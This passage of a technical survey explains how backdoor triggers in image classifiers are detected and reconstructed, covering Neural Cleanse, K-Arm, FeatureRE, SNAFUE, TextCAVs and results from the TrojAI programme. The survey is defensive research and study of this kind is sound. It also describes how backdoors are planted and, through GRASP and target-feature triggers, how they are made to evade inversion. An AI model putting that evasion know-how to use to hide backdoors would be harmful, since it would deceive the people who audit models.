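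Running every search for ten steps and continuing only those with the smallest masks saves time, but masks shrink at different rates. In one TrojAI network, the true target had a larger mask than many other classes until the fifth round of optimisation, so an early cut would have removed it. K-Arm runs every search for two rounds and then repeatedly picks one to continue, favouring masks that are small and shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so a search that starts badly can still be continued. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm takes 62% to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and ABS. K-Arm still optimises a mask and a pattern in pixels, so it recovers the same kind of pattern as the earlier methods.

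### Triggers that are not compact in pixels

A texture such as elephant skin changes every pixel, and it changes each photograph differently, so no single small mask and pattern can reproduce it. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), dealt with this by moving the mask inside the network. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network after the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into features, and the second part, B, turns the features into a label. They had noticed that images with the trigger share nearly the same values on a small set of features, whatever else they show. FeatureRE therefore looks for a mask m over the features, and a set of values v, such that

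B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x) + m ⊙ v)

gives the target class for clean images x.

The difficulty is that arbitrary feature values may not correspond to any possible image. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network, F, to alter whole images, and takes v from the altered images:

v = mean(m ⊙ A(F(x))).

During the search, F(x) must stay close to x, the masked features must vary little between altered images, and the mask must stay small. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the recovered features make the model classify more than 80% of images as the target class.

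One test used WaNet, an attack whose trigger slightly warps the whole image. FeatureRE correctly classified 90% of 20 digit recognisers, half of which had the backdoor. ABS and K-Arm each classified 75% correctly and TABOR 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Across all its experiments, FeatureRE averaged 93%.

Much the same group generalised the idea a year later. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, argue that earlier methods fail on new triggers because they leave out the space in which the attacker designed the trigger. UNICORN learns a transformation φ from pixels into another representation, such as frequencies, inserts the trigger there, and converts the result back into an image:

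x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ Δ).

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. Reese and colleagues summarise tests on eight attacks in which the recovered triggers had an average success rate of 95.6%.

Both methods make the result harder to inspect by eye. The user may have no patch to examine, only photographs before and after a transformation, and FeatureRE requires each pair to be similar. A user might recognise elephant skin from such a pair but would probably not notice a slight warp.

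Searching among features can also make simple triggers harder to find. Xu and colleagues found that BTI-DBF, which they considered the best inversion method at the time, could miss an ordinary patch backdoor because the backdoor's features did not stand out enough. BTI-DBF uses a mask to separate the features that support correct labels from those that belong to the backdoor. It does not penalise the mask's size, so the mask can grow to cover every feature, leaving none assigned to the backdoor. Xu and colleagues solved this problem by adding a size penalty like the one in Neural Cleanse.

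### Results from the TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues published the programme's final results in January 2026, although its detection rounds on image classifiers ran between 2020 and 2022. Their figures for trigger inversion cover teams from Purdue University, SRI International and Indiana University Bloomington.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
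| August 2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
| December 2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
| February 2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 (0.48) | – |

The main figure in each cell is the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The figure in brackets is the cross-entropy of the detector's predictions, where lower is better. A detector that always gave a 50% chance of a backdoor would get 0.69. Indiana's much higher cross-entropies mean its detectors were sometimes confidently wrong, even though they ranked the networks better than chance.

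The good results depend on more than inversion. SRI's method, TopoTrigger, favours masks with few separate pieces and produces several different candidates. It then passes their shape, colour and success rate to a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored networks. Accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training networks, but a user with one suspect network would not have this training set. In the last of these rounds, the teams used inversion mainly for polygon triggers and generally detected colour filters by other means.

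Reese and colleagues consider inversion successful in more than half of the programme's rounds, including those on other kinds of network, but they also list several limits. Inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, at least among the network's features. It needs a lot of computing and careful tuning. It works less well when several triggers share one target, or when the trigger looks like an ordinary part of the data, as a fork does. Attackers can also make backdoors harder to invert. The Indiana team developed GRASP, which changes how a network responds to images close to the triggered ones. Gradient-based inversion then failed to detect the backdoor, even though the backdoor was no less effective.

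A high AUC does not show that the recovered pattern looks like the trigger, because AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the networks. Reese and colleagues compared recovered patterns with planted triggers in a separate experiment on the September 2022 networks. They optimised small patches on traffic signs and examined those that worked on more than 80% of images in backdoored networks. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches sent images to the same target as that trigger. Most of the examples they show resemble the planted polygons, but one reproduced the effect of a colour filter despite being a small patch.

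### Unplanted triggers

The same search finds triggers in networks that nobody has tampered with. Shen and colleagues suggest that pasting a dog's nose onto photographs of cats may make a network label them as dogs. In one clean TrojAI network, they recovered a small pattern that changed one traffic sign's label to that of a similar sign, and the pattern resembled the symbol in the middle of that second sign. Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported a backdoor. This was a false alarm about tampering, but an attacker could still exploit the pattern.

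Reese and colleagues counted the clean networks that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged as backdoored. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of all clean networks. Unplanted triggers could be one cause, but the count alone isn't enough to establish that.

The patch experiment gives more direct evidence. After Reese and colleagues excluded patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, the remaining patches had similar success rates in clean and backdoored networks. These rates were generally well below those of the planted triggers, which worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that unplanted triggers did not appear to distort the programme's measurements. But the networks in this experiment were trained adversarially, which makes a network more resistant to small input changes meant to fool it. The Purdue team found that unplanted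 triggers were common in the August 2020 round, where the networks lacked this training, so the conclusion may not extend to networks in general.

K-Arm tries to filter out these triggers by searching in both directions between two classes. If the classes are similar, small patterns can turn each into the other. The green star that turns wallets into orangutans should work only one way, and turning orangutans into wallets would need a much larger mask.

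Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (2022), compare internal features instead. Their method, Ex-Ray, takes a trigger that another method such as ABS has recovered, and checks whether its effect matches the ordinary differences between the source class V and the target class T. It first runs clean images of both classes through the network up to an inner layer, which gives the activations g(x) of each channel. It then looks for the smallest mask M over these channels such that exchanging the masked channels also exchanges the labels:

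h(M ⊙ g(x_V) + (1 − M) ⊙ g(x_T)) = V,

h(M ⊙ g(x_T) + (1 − M) ⊙ g(x_V)) = T,

where h is the rest of the network. Both conditions are necessary because a pattern can turn a wallet into a cicada by hiding the leather as well as by adding wings. A comparison that looked only for added wings could mistake such a pattern for a planted trigger.

Ex-Ray repeats this with source images before and after it applies the recovered trigger. If M₁ is the mask for the two classes and M₂ the mask for the trigger, it treats the trigger as unplanted when

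Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂),

which means that the overlap makes up more than a share β of the smaller mask. Suppose that wallets and cicadas differ in channels for wings, eyes and leather, each with a mask value of 1. A recovered trigger that uses wings (1) and eyes (0.5) has an overlap of 1.5, which is its entire mask, so Ex-Ray treats it as unplanted. A trigger that uses a fork channel (1) and a little of the wing channel (0.2) has an overlap of 0.2 out of 1.2, or 17%. Unless β is very low, this trigger remains suspicious. In practice the masks are imprecise, so Ex-Ray also tests whether each mask can change the labels in the other's comparison.

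On the training networks of TrojAI's second to fourth rounds, Ex-Ray removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. The benefit was largest in the fourth round, where adding Ex-Ray raised the AUC of ABS on the hidden test networks from 0.55 to 0.90.

An attacker can weaken the comparison by using features of the target class as the trigger. Liu and colleagues tried this with the target class "dog", using parts of a dog photograph as four triggers and planting each in ten networks. With Ex-Ray, ABS detected every network that had one of the two smallest triggers, but only half of those with the largest. Liu and colleagues doubt that this is a meaningful attack, because the largest trigger already made clean networks label 70% of images as dogs. Such triggers still make it harder to tell whether somebody planted the association, because the network could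 have learned it from ordinary photographs of dogs.

Liu and colleagues compare features inside the network partly because the recovered patterns are often too noisy to compare as images. In their example, the patterns from a backdoored face recogniser and a clean one are both unrecognisable. Other patterns are clearer. When the planted trigger was the reflection of a triangular sign, the recovered pattern contained triangular shapes. In a clean network, the pattern for "deer" resembled antlers. When the optimiser can set each pixel freely, getting a recognisable pattern depends partly on luck, so some later methods use an image generator to produce the patch.

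## Recognisable triggers from image generators and real photographs

An image generator mostly produces pictures like those it was trained on, so using one to search for a trigger is less likely to produce noise. The methods that do this build on the adversarial patch, a sticker that makes a network give a chosen label to almost any scene. The patch was designed to attack ordinary networks, but the procedure for making it can also be used to look for a planted trigger.

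### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16, an older convolutional network, labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the answer became "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make such a patch p for a target class t, they solve

p* = argmax_p E_{x,l,τ}[ log P(t | A(p, x, l, τ)) ],

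where A rotates and rescales the patch according to τ and pastes it at position l in a photograph x. Each step draws new photographs, positions and transformations, and changes the patch so as to raise the average. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest mask at one fixed position, whereas this method sets the size in advance and moves the patch around, which should suit a fork better.

Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a photograph often contains several objects but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which object is most prominent. The patch supplies stronger evidence for "toaster" than a real toaster does. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which worked far less often.

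The objective does not account for how a patch looks to people, so an effective patch may consist of fine patterns that the network responds to but nobody can name. It can even look like something irrelevant. Brown and colleagues made some patches resemble a tie-dyed peace sign, and these kept much of their effectiveness. A user who found one might reasonably but wrongly conclude that peace signs were the trigger.

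### Searching through an image generator

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made two patches that caused an ordinary ResNet-50 to label bees as flies. The patch they optimised pixel by pixel was full of fine patterns and had no coherent object, while the one they made with a generator showed coloured circles.

The generator was BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. BigGAN learned to do this in competition with a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell generated pictures from real photographs. The method keeps BigGAN's weights fixed and adds a perturbation δ to the activations of one of its internal layers:

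p = G₂(G₁(z) + δ),

where G₁ stands for the layers before the perturbation and G₂ for those after it. The optimiser adjusts δ instead of the pixels. Because G₂ has learned to turn activations into the shapes and textures of photographs, most changes to δ alter something recognisable, such as the colour of an object. Casper and colleagues also found that slight changes to z improved the patches.

The search minimises

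E_{x,l,τ}[ ℓ(t, f(A(p, x, l, τ))) ] + λ₁TV(p) + λ₂D(p) + λ₃H(C(p)) − λ₄ℓ(t, C(p)).

The expected loss is much the same as for an ordinary adversarial patch, and TV again penalises fine noise. The remaining terms are optional and concern the patch alone. D(p) is large when the discriminator classifies the patch as fake. C is a classifier, which can be a different network from the suspect one. H is the entropy of C's output, which is low when C gives nearly all the probability to one class. The last term favours patches that C does not classify as the target. Together, the optional terms favour a realistic picture of something specific other than the target class.

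The last term matters most when searching for the fork, because it counteracts the tendency to draw insects. But C should then be a separate, clean network, because the backdoored network might label a picture of a fork "cicada", and the term would push the search away from the trigger.

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the method. With each, they made patches until they had 250 that the network did not label as the target class when shown alone. The version with neither the generator nor any of the optional terms, which is the method of Brown and colleagues, was the least effective at changing labels. Restricting the search to a generator's pictures therefore did not make the patches less effective in this comparison. Ordinary photographs of the target class, pasted in as patches, gave the target class an average probability of only 0.0024.

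However, BigGAN does not generate every kind of trigger equally well. It was trained on ImageNet, and when Casper's group later built the benchmark that includes the fork, they deliberately chose natural-feature triggers that are not ImageNet classes. Forks would have appeared in BigGAN's training images only as details in pictures of other things, and a smiley emoji should be even harder for it to generate.

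Even a patch with clearly recognisable content may change the label because of "hidden motifs", patterns that a person overlooks. Casper and colleagues tested this possibility by pasting in real photographs instead. The coloured circles in the bee patch suggested a traffic light, and in one example, pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee changed the answer from "bee" at 55% to "fly" at 97%. The photograph could not contain any motif that the optimiser had hidden in the patch, so the result supports the interpretation that the recognisable content matters. However, they showed only the six most affected of 50 source images for each attack, so these examples establish that such associations exist but not how reliable they are.

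The traffic light is an unplanted trigger, and it depends on the source image. The patches that turned traffic lights into flies looked different from those that turned bees into flies. A user looking for a class-universal trigger such as the green star would therefore have to optimise the patch on images of wallets.

### Finetuning the generator

Perturbing a generator gives one patch per search. In RFLA-Gen, which Casper and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, the optimiser changes the generator's weights instead. Each new list z gives another patch without a new search, so a user can produce many candidates quickly and keep the best. The patches look different from those made by perturbation, but they may still resemble one another, because training can also lower the loss by making the generator repeat the same effective pattern.

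RFLA-Gen2, an entry by Yun and colleagues in the SaTML competition, adds a comparison with a clean network. Casper and colleagues explain that a natural-feature backdoor may also affect classes that look like its trigger. For example, if a clean network labels a picture of a fork "spatula", planting the fork backdoor may make the network confuse real spatulas with cicadas, which look nothing like them. Comparing the two networks' predictions reveals this. RFLA-Gen2 then takes the generated patches that change labels most strongly and checks whether the network labels the patch itself as one of the newly confused classes. It also trains the generator to avoid patches that resemble the target, and selects patches from several training runs.

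Yun and colleagues named all four undisclosed triggers. Their method needs a clean network for the same task, which was easy to get in the competition because the backdoored network was a finetuned version of a public one. A user who bought a network trained on private data might have nothing to compare it with.

### Replacing the synthetic patch with photographs

A person had to look at the coloured circles and think of a traffic light. SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings) automates this step by finding photographs that have a similar effect inside the network. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes it in full.

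The method first makes 30 synthetic patches with a perturbed generator and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most. These patches need not look realistic, so the method drops the terms for realism but keeps the one that discourages resemblance to the target.

The suspect network then processes each of the ten patches and 265,457 natural images separately. For each picture, SNAFUE records the activations of the penultimate layer, a list of numbers called its embedding. Pictures with similar embeddings give the network's last layer similar inputs, even if they look different to a person.

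Some of these numbers matter more than others. If a neuron responds about equally to all ten synthetic patches, it probably has something to do with why they work. SNAFUE therefore gives neuron j the weight

wⱼ = max(0, 1 − σⱼ/μⱼ),

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation across the patches. With three patches and activations of 4, 5 and 6, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the weight is 0.8. With activations of 0, 0 and 9, the standard deviation exceeds the mean and the weight is zero.

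A second weight favours the more successful patches. If patch i raises the target's probability by δᵢ on average, its weight is

hᵢ = (δᵢ − δ_min) / (δ_max − δ_min).

SNAFUE multiplies each patch's whole embedding by a weight, hᵢ, and compares the result with the natural embeddings by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's magnitude, so the formula, taken literally, only removes the worst patch, whose weight is zero.

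SNAFUE next keeps the 300 natural images most similar to any of the synthetic patches, leaving out those for which the network ranks the target among its ten most likely classes. It pastes each image at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class and returns the ten natural images that raise the target's probability most. This takes 15,000 runs of the network for each pair of classes, whereas testing the whole pool would take over 13 million. SNAFUE needs to compute the pool's embeddings only once for all pairs.

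The rule for leaving images out makes sense on an ordinary network, where it removes pictures of the target, but on a backdoored network it could also remove pictures of the trigger. A close-up of a fork may well put "cicada" among the ten most likely classes, because the backdoor links forks to that class. Using a clean network for this step would avoid the problem.

SNAFUE can also only return images that are in its pool. Casper and colleagues list the pool's sources as four collections of photographs and four trojan triggers, presumably the patches from their benchmark. Including the triggers makes a planted patch much easier to find than it would be for a user, whose collection would contain the right emoji only by luck. Forks are common in photographs, but SNAFUE shrinks every natural image to 64 by 64 pixels, so a fork beside a plate would be tiny, and the best match could be a picture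 of a meal.

### SNAFUE on an ordinary network

Casper and colleagues tested SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 with no planted backdoor. They defined a patch's success rate as the share of images given the target label with the patch, minus the share given that label without it. SNAFUE found successful natural patches for all nine earlier natural-patch attacks on ImageNet networks that they knew of, three of them from Casper's own work. Designing those attacks had required a person to interpret pictures and use trial and error.

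They then took each of the 1,000 classes as a source and used the five classes the network most often confused it with as targets. This gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches. Of these patches, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded on at least half of the source images, and many had an obvious theme. Patches showing cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and patches showing young children made it label a bicycle for two as a tricycle. Other themes, such as parallel lines for the spatula class, seem to reflect the network's internal features more than any bias in the photographs.

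The control condition used patches cut from the centres of target-class photographs, with the best selected in the same proportion. These succeeded 10.4% of the time. Part of the target itself is therefore more effective than SNAFUE at changing a label, at least between similar classes. SNAFUE's advantage is that it tries to find something other than the target, which a search for a planted trigger requires. It did not always succeed. For one attack meant to make the network label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, it returned pictures of African elephants.

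Unrelated classes were much harder. Casper and colleagues chose ten kinds of clothing as sources and ten traffic-related targets, such as fire engines and street signs. Most synthetic patches succeeded on more than half of the images, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. The benchmark's planted pairs are random, so they are usually unrelated, like wallets and orangutans. A photograph that reliably changes one such label to the other would be fairly strong evidence of an unusual association, and much stronger evidence than a synthetic patch that does the same, because SNAFUE rarely finds such photographs for ordinary networks.

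SNAFUE's results were similar with any number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64, probably because the patches repeated the same features. If they all exploit one weakness between two classes, SNAFUE will return photographs related to that weakness and may miss a planted trigger that works differently.

### Accessories as triggers in face recognition

Face recognition allows a smaller pool of candidate triggers, because people can wear only certain things without attracting attention. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) searched among sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and fake moustaches. Raj posted the paper in 2025, but a conference had accepted it in 2021, so it predates SNAFUE.

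For a suspected target class t, the method first looks for a perturbation v to add to clean faces:

min_v E_x[ ℓ(t, f(x + v)) + λ₁TV(v) + λ₂‖v‖₁ ].

The result may be only a coloured smudge. The method then slides each accessory over it at several sizes and finds where their pixels match best. It pastes the accessory on clean faces at that position and size, counts how many receive the label t, and ranks the accessories by this count. The method compares colours and positions directly, unlike SNAFUE, which compares pictures by their activations. Direct comparison is reasonable for aligned faces, where sunglasses are always in about the same place, but would probably work badly for forks.

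Raj and colleagues trained 50 networks with one accessory as the trigger and ten that required two accessories at once, such as a red hat and a blue bow tie. Their search used 50 accessories similar but not identical to the attacker's. In a second test, they added 101 unrelated objects. They compared the method with a brute-force search that pasted every object at many positions and sizes.

| Test | Planted type and colour in top five, guided search | Same, brute force | Mean success of recovered trigger, guided search | Same, brute force |
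|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accessory | 74% | 56% | 94% | 91% |
| One accessory, with 101 extra objects | 68% | 38% | 96% | 90% |
| Two accessories | 20% | 0% | 89% | 49% |

For two accessories, the method divides the perturbation into regions and searches each one separately, leaving the raw perturbation in the others. This avoids testing every pair. The method found effective combinations far more often than it found the planted one. Even with a single accessory, 92% of the recovered triggers worked on more than 80% of faces, but only 74% of the searches ranked the right type and colour in the top five. So in at least nine of the 50 networks, the user would have found an effective object without learning which one the attacker chose. Raj and colleagues suggest that the attacker introduced these extra triggers by accident during training.

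The same search can test for a backdoor by checking every class and flagging any whose best accessory works on more than 80% of faces. In tests on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, this caught 94% of the backdoored ones but also flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to unintended associations in the clean networks. These associations may be worth fixing, but with so many false alarms, a flag is weak evidence of tampering. Raj and colleagues also pasted the accessories onto images digitally, so their experiments don't show whether a person wearing the recovered sunglasses would get the same result.

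### Captioning and redrawing a patch

Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion, or FEUD, makes a rough patch easier to recognise by redrawing it. Moore, Shriver and others at Carnegie Mellon University entered it in the SaTML competition. Its first stage resembles the adversarial patch method, with extra terms that reduce noise and increase contrast. Another term penalises resemblance to five typical pictures of the target class, which the user supplies, according to Moore and Shriver. The second stage uses CLIP to caption the patch. In the third, a diffusion model redraws the patch as a more natural picture that fits the caption.

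Some of the captions that Reese and colleagues list for the twelve public triggers are helpful. The caption for the fork mentions a fork on a plate with another fork, the one for the green star mentions a green star-shaped object, and the one for the apple describes someone holding "a blue and green object". The results for the style triggers were worse. Elephant skin was captioned as a plate of food with a banana, and the jaguar texture as a dog standing in the grass. These two backdoors target ice cream and the vizsla, a breed of dog, so the first stage may have recovered features of the target despite the penalty.

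If the caption is wrong, the last stage will probably make the mistake more convincing, because the diffusion model will draw a clear dog where the original patch was vague. Reese and colleagues say that FEUD was mainly meant for patch triggers. Shriver describes it as "still very experimental" in Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*.

### The cost of a recognisable picture

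All of these methods rely on an image prior, an assumption about which pictures are likely. Direct pixel optimisation has almost none, a generator or diffusion model has a strong one, and a fixed pool of photographs restricts the result to those photographs. A stronger prior makes the result easier to recognise, but more of the result comes from the prior instead of the suspect network.

The cost is easy to see if the search maximises

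s(x) + λ log p(x),

where s(x) is the picture's effect on the network, p(x) is how likely it is under the prior, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Suppose a bare fork has an effect of 12, and a fork on a plate has an effect of 11.5 because the plate slightly weakens it. Forks usually appear with plates, so let log p be 3 higher for the second picture. With λ = 0.1, the bare fork wins, by 12 to 11.8 (taking its own log p as zero). With λ = 0.5, the fork on the plate wins, by 13 to 12. The plate is now in the picture even though it makes the trigger less effective, and a user might well report "tableware" or "a meal" as the trigger.

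Casper and colleagues report that Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered Prototype Generation in the competition, accepted that a stronger prior could make features easier to recognise but wanted to avoid artefacts that look sensible without reflecting what the network has learned. Weak priors also allow for uncommon features that a generator may be unable to draw. However, the resulting images may be too hard to recognise to be of much use, even if they are faithful to the network.

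FEUD's refined picture needs checking most, because the method's final stage improves the picture's appearance without measuring its effect on the suspect network. To check it, the user pastes the rough patch and the refined picture into the same clean photographs, at the same positions and sizes, and counts how often each produces the target label. These photographs should not have been used to make the patch. If the rough patch works on 60% of them and the refined picture on 5%, the diffusion model has removed whatever the network was responding to.

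If the refined picture works nearly as well, the user still has to find out which part matters. It would help to remove the fork and leave the plate, and to paste in photographs of several different forks without plates. Testing the same pictures on a clean network, if one is available, would show whether the association is specific to the suspect network.

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, build a test of this kind into their method. They also use a diffusion model, but let the suspect network guide it at every step. As the model turns noise into a picture, they shift each step in the direction

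∇ₓ log[ f(t | x) / f(s | x) ],

which makes the target class t more likely and the source class s less likely. They add random noise at each step to discourage fragile patterns that work only with exact pixel values. They then add the finished picture δ to new images of the source class and compute

score = E_x[ P(t | x + δ) − P(s | x + δ) ].

A score near 1 means that the picture moves almost all the probability from the source to the target, and a score near −1 means that it has almost no effect. Mirzaei and colleagues expect much higher scores in backdoored networks than in clean ones, and they report up to 7.1% higher accuracy than earlier methods at telling the two apart on BackdoorBench. However, the score applies to the whole picture, so if a picture of a fork on a plate scored highly, the score wouldn't show whether the plate contributed.

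## Concepts, directions and sparse features inside the network

Every method so far produces an image that someone has to interpret. A user can also examine the network's activations directly, and try to name what they represent or find the part that changes the label. This doesn't require an image generator to draw a recognisable trigger, such as a fork, but the user has to decide which part of the activations to examine.

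### Why a trigger may not sit in one neuron

Training does not favour storing a trigger in a single neuron. *FaceHack* (2020) used facial characteristics as triggers for face recognisers and found that several neurons in the penultimate layer became strongly active when a trigger was present. It infers that ABS, which looks for individual neurons responsible for a backdoor, would miss such triggers.

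A direction can capture a pattern of this kind. If a layer has m neurons, a direction v is a list of m numbers whose squares add up to 1, and the activation along it is

h(x)·v = Σⱼ hⱼ(x)vⱼ.

A single neuron corresponds to a direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. Suppose a trigger raises each of 100 neurons by 0.5, and each neuron's activation normally varies between images with a standard deviation of 1. No single neuron looks unusual, because a shift of half a standard deviation is well within the normal range. But along the direction that gives each of these neurons a weight of 0.1, the trigger raises the activation by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5. If the neurons vary independently, the standard deviation along this direction is still 1, so the trigger shifts the activation by five standard deviations.

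Networks can also represent more features than they have neurons, so several features have to share a neuron. That may be why a single neuron can respond to both cat faces and car bodies. The disadvantage of directions is that a layer of 2,048 neurons has infinitely many of them, so a user needs a way to choose which to examine.

### Choosing directions with words

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction that represents a concept such as "fork" in a network's activations. An earlier method needed example images to find the vector for each concept. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) uses typed words instead, relying on CLIP, which places images and text in one space.

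The method first learns to translate between CLIP and the suspect network. For an image x, let e(x) be CLIP's embedding and h(x) the suspect network's penultimate activations. A linear map M goes from CLIP's space to the network's, and a second map N goes back. Training makes each map predict the other model's output for the same image, by minimising

‖M(e(x)) − h(x)‖² + ‖N(h(x)) − e(x)‖².

These terms involve only images, because an image classifier can't process text. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also penalise any change in an embedding when it is mapped to the other space and back. For a piece of text c, the penalty is ‖N(M(e(c))) − e(c)‖, and there are similar terms for images. They trained both maps on a fifth of the ImageNet training images.

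The concept vector is then v_c = M(e(c)), CLIP's embedding of the word after translation into the network's activations. To measure how much the concept affects a class, the method takes the dot product of this vector with the gradient of the class's logit. Since the logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations, its gradient is just the list of weights, and the sensitivity of class t to concept c is

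S(c, t) = Σⱼ wₜⱼv_cⱼ.

The result is the same for every image, so once M exists, testing a new word requires no images. A user could quickly score thousands of words against all 1,000 classes without knowing the target class in advance.

A ranking by sensitivity alone has the same problem as a picture of the target logit. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the ten highest-ranked concepts for "orangutan" were all primates, including gibbon, macaque and the orangutan itself. In the backdoored network, insects would probably come first for "cicada". Casper and colleagues describe how Nicolson dealt with this in the SaTML competition, where the method led to correct guesses for all four undisclosed triggers. Nicolson ranked concepts by the difference

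S_suspect(c, t) − S_clean(c, t),

using the public ImageNet network for comparison. Suppose the cicada logit has a sensitivity to "insect" of 3.0 in the suspect network and 3.1 in the clean one, while for "fork" the values are 0.9 and −0.2. "Insect" has by far the higher sensitivity in the suspect network, but its difference is −0.1, against 1.1 for "fork".

Like RFLA-Gen2, this method needs a clean network for the same task. Unlike the pair in the competition, two separately trained networks would differ in many other ways, and some of those differences could rank above the trigger.

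The word list must also include a word for the trigger, or for something close to it. Nicolson and colleagues built theirs by prompting a language model for things commonly seen around each ImageNet class, for its visible parts and for broader categories. They removed concepts longer than two words and kept only the shortest of each group that CLIP treated as near-synonyms. Such a list could easily include "fork", since forks appear around several kinds of food, but "smiley emoji" is less likely. Users can add words, but only for triggers they think of. A word on the list can still fail if M translates it badly. M learns from ordinary photographs, so its vector for an emoji would be an extrapolation.

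Nicolson and colleagues also tested the method on chest X-rays, using sentences from clinical reports in place of single words. They removed every training patient who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker, in the image. Of the 50 sentences that most affected the collapsed-lung class, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data. The share of sentences related to the condition itself fell from 56% to 4%. This is good evidence that the method can reveal a shortcut, but every remaining collapsed-lung training image contained a device, and a backdoor planted with one image in 1,500 could leave a much weaker trace.

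Even the network trained on the full data had many unrelated sentences near the top of its list. Nicolson and colleagues suggest three possible causes: unexpected features in the network, errors in M, and noise in the gradient. Noise seems least likely, because the gradient in the penultimate layer consists of fixed weights. A strange word at the top of the list could therefore be a trigger or a translation error, and the user would have to test it on photographs to tell which.

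### Directions from a known trigger

Someone who already has the trigger can find its direction by subtraction. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study how backdoors work rather than to find them. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. An additional class token gathers information from the others and determines the label. Each layer adds its output to the tokens, and the running total is called the residual stream.

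For layer l, they took clean images x, added the trigger to make x′, and averaged the change in the activations:

r = mean( hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x) ).

The two images in a pair are identical except for the trigger, so most of what they have in common cancels out. r was calculated both for the class token alone and for all tokens together. A natural-feature trigger such as the fork would be harder to study this way, because paired photographs of the same table with and without a fork aren't usually available.

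A difference between averages shows only that r accompanies the trigger. To test whether it causes the wrong label, Karayalçin and colleagues added r to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered images, which is known as steering. They also removed the direction from the network permanently by changing the weights that write to the residual stream:

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW,

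where r̂ is the chosen direction, scaled to length 1. The product r̂ᵀW measures how much the weights write along r̂, and subtracting r̂r̂ᵀW reduces this to zero while leaving all perpendicular directions unchanged.

The averages below cover 33 networks whose backdoors originally worked on more than 90% of triggered images.

| Intervention | Images given the target label | Triggered images given their true label |
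|---|---|---|
| None, triggered images | 97.7% | 2.1% |
| Add r to clean images, class token only | 67.6% | – |
| Add r to clean images, all tokens | 93.7% | – |
| Subtract r from triggered images, class token only | – | 21.3% |
| Subtract r from triggered images, all tokens | – | 53.8% |
| Remove r̂ from the weights | 6.7% | 64.7% |

Removing the direction from the weights lowered clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. It reduced the attack success rate below 5% for every attack except one, which blended a fixed pattern into the images of a 100-class dataset. This is strong evidence that most of these backdoors relied on one direction. But all of these results depend on knowing the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues also needed it to choose the layer, because they based that choice on how well steering worked.

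Karayalçin and colleagues also used the direction r to follow the trigger through the layers. A patch trigger affects particular tokens. Steering all the tokens worked from the earliest layers, but the trigger information reached the class token later, in some networks only in the last few layers. The effect of a distributed trigger such as WaNet's warp varies from image to image, so steering with a fixed r worked less well in early layers, but the class token picked up the trigger sooner. They explain that each token can detect a small disturbance on its own, whereas recognising a patch depends more on position. The blended trigger behaved more like a patch even though it covers the whole image, because different parts of a fixed picture appear in different tokens.

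They also tried a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. It looks for early layers that write unusually strongly in the direction of one class. If cᵢ is the list of final weights for class i, and Wₗ contains the weights of early layer l, the score is

sᵢ = Σₗ (number of entries of |cᵢᵀWₗ| above t),

where t is a threshold. The detector then computes

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t),

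where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores except the highest. If the top class has 40 large entries, the next has 4 and σ is 2, Z is 18. The detector flags any network with Z above 3, and the top class is the suspected target.

The method took about a minute per network. It easily detected WaNet and another subtle whole-image trigger, gave borderline results for a third, and failed completely on patch triggers. The user also has to choose the threshold and the number of layers. It could complement trigger inversion, which handles patches better than warps, but it would give the user only a target class, with no description of the trigger.

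### Trigger activation change

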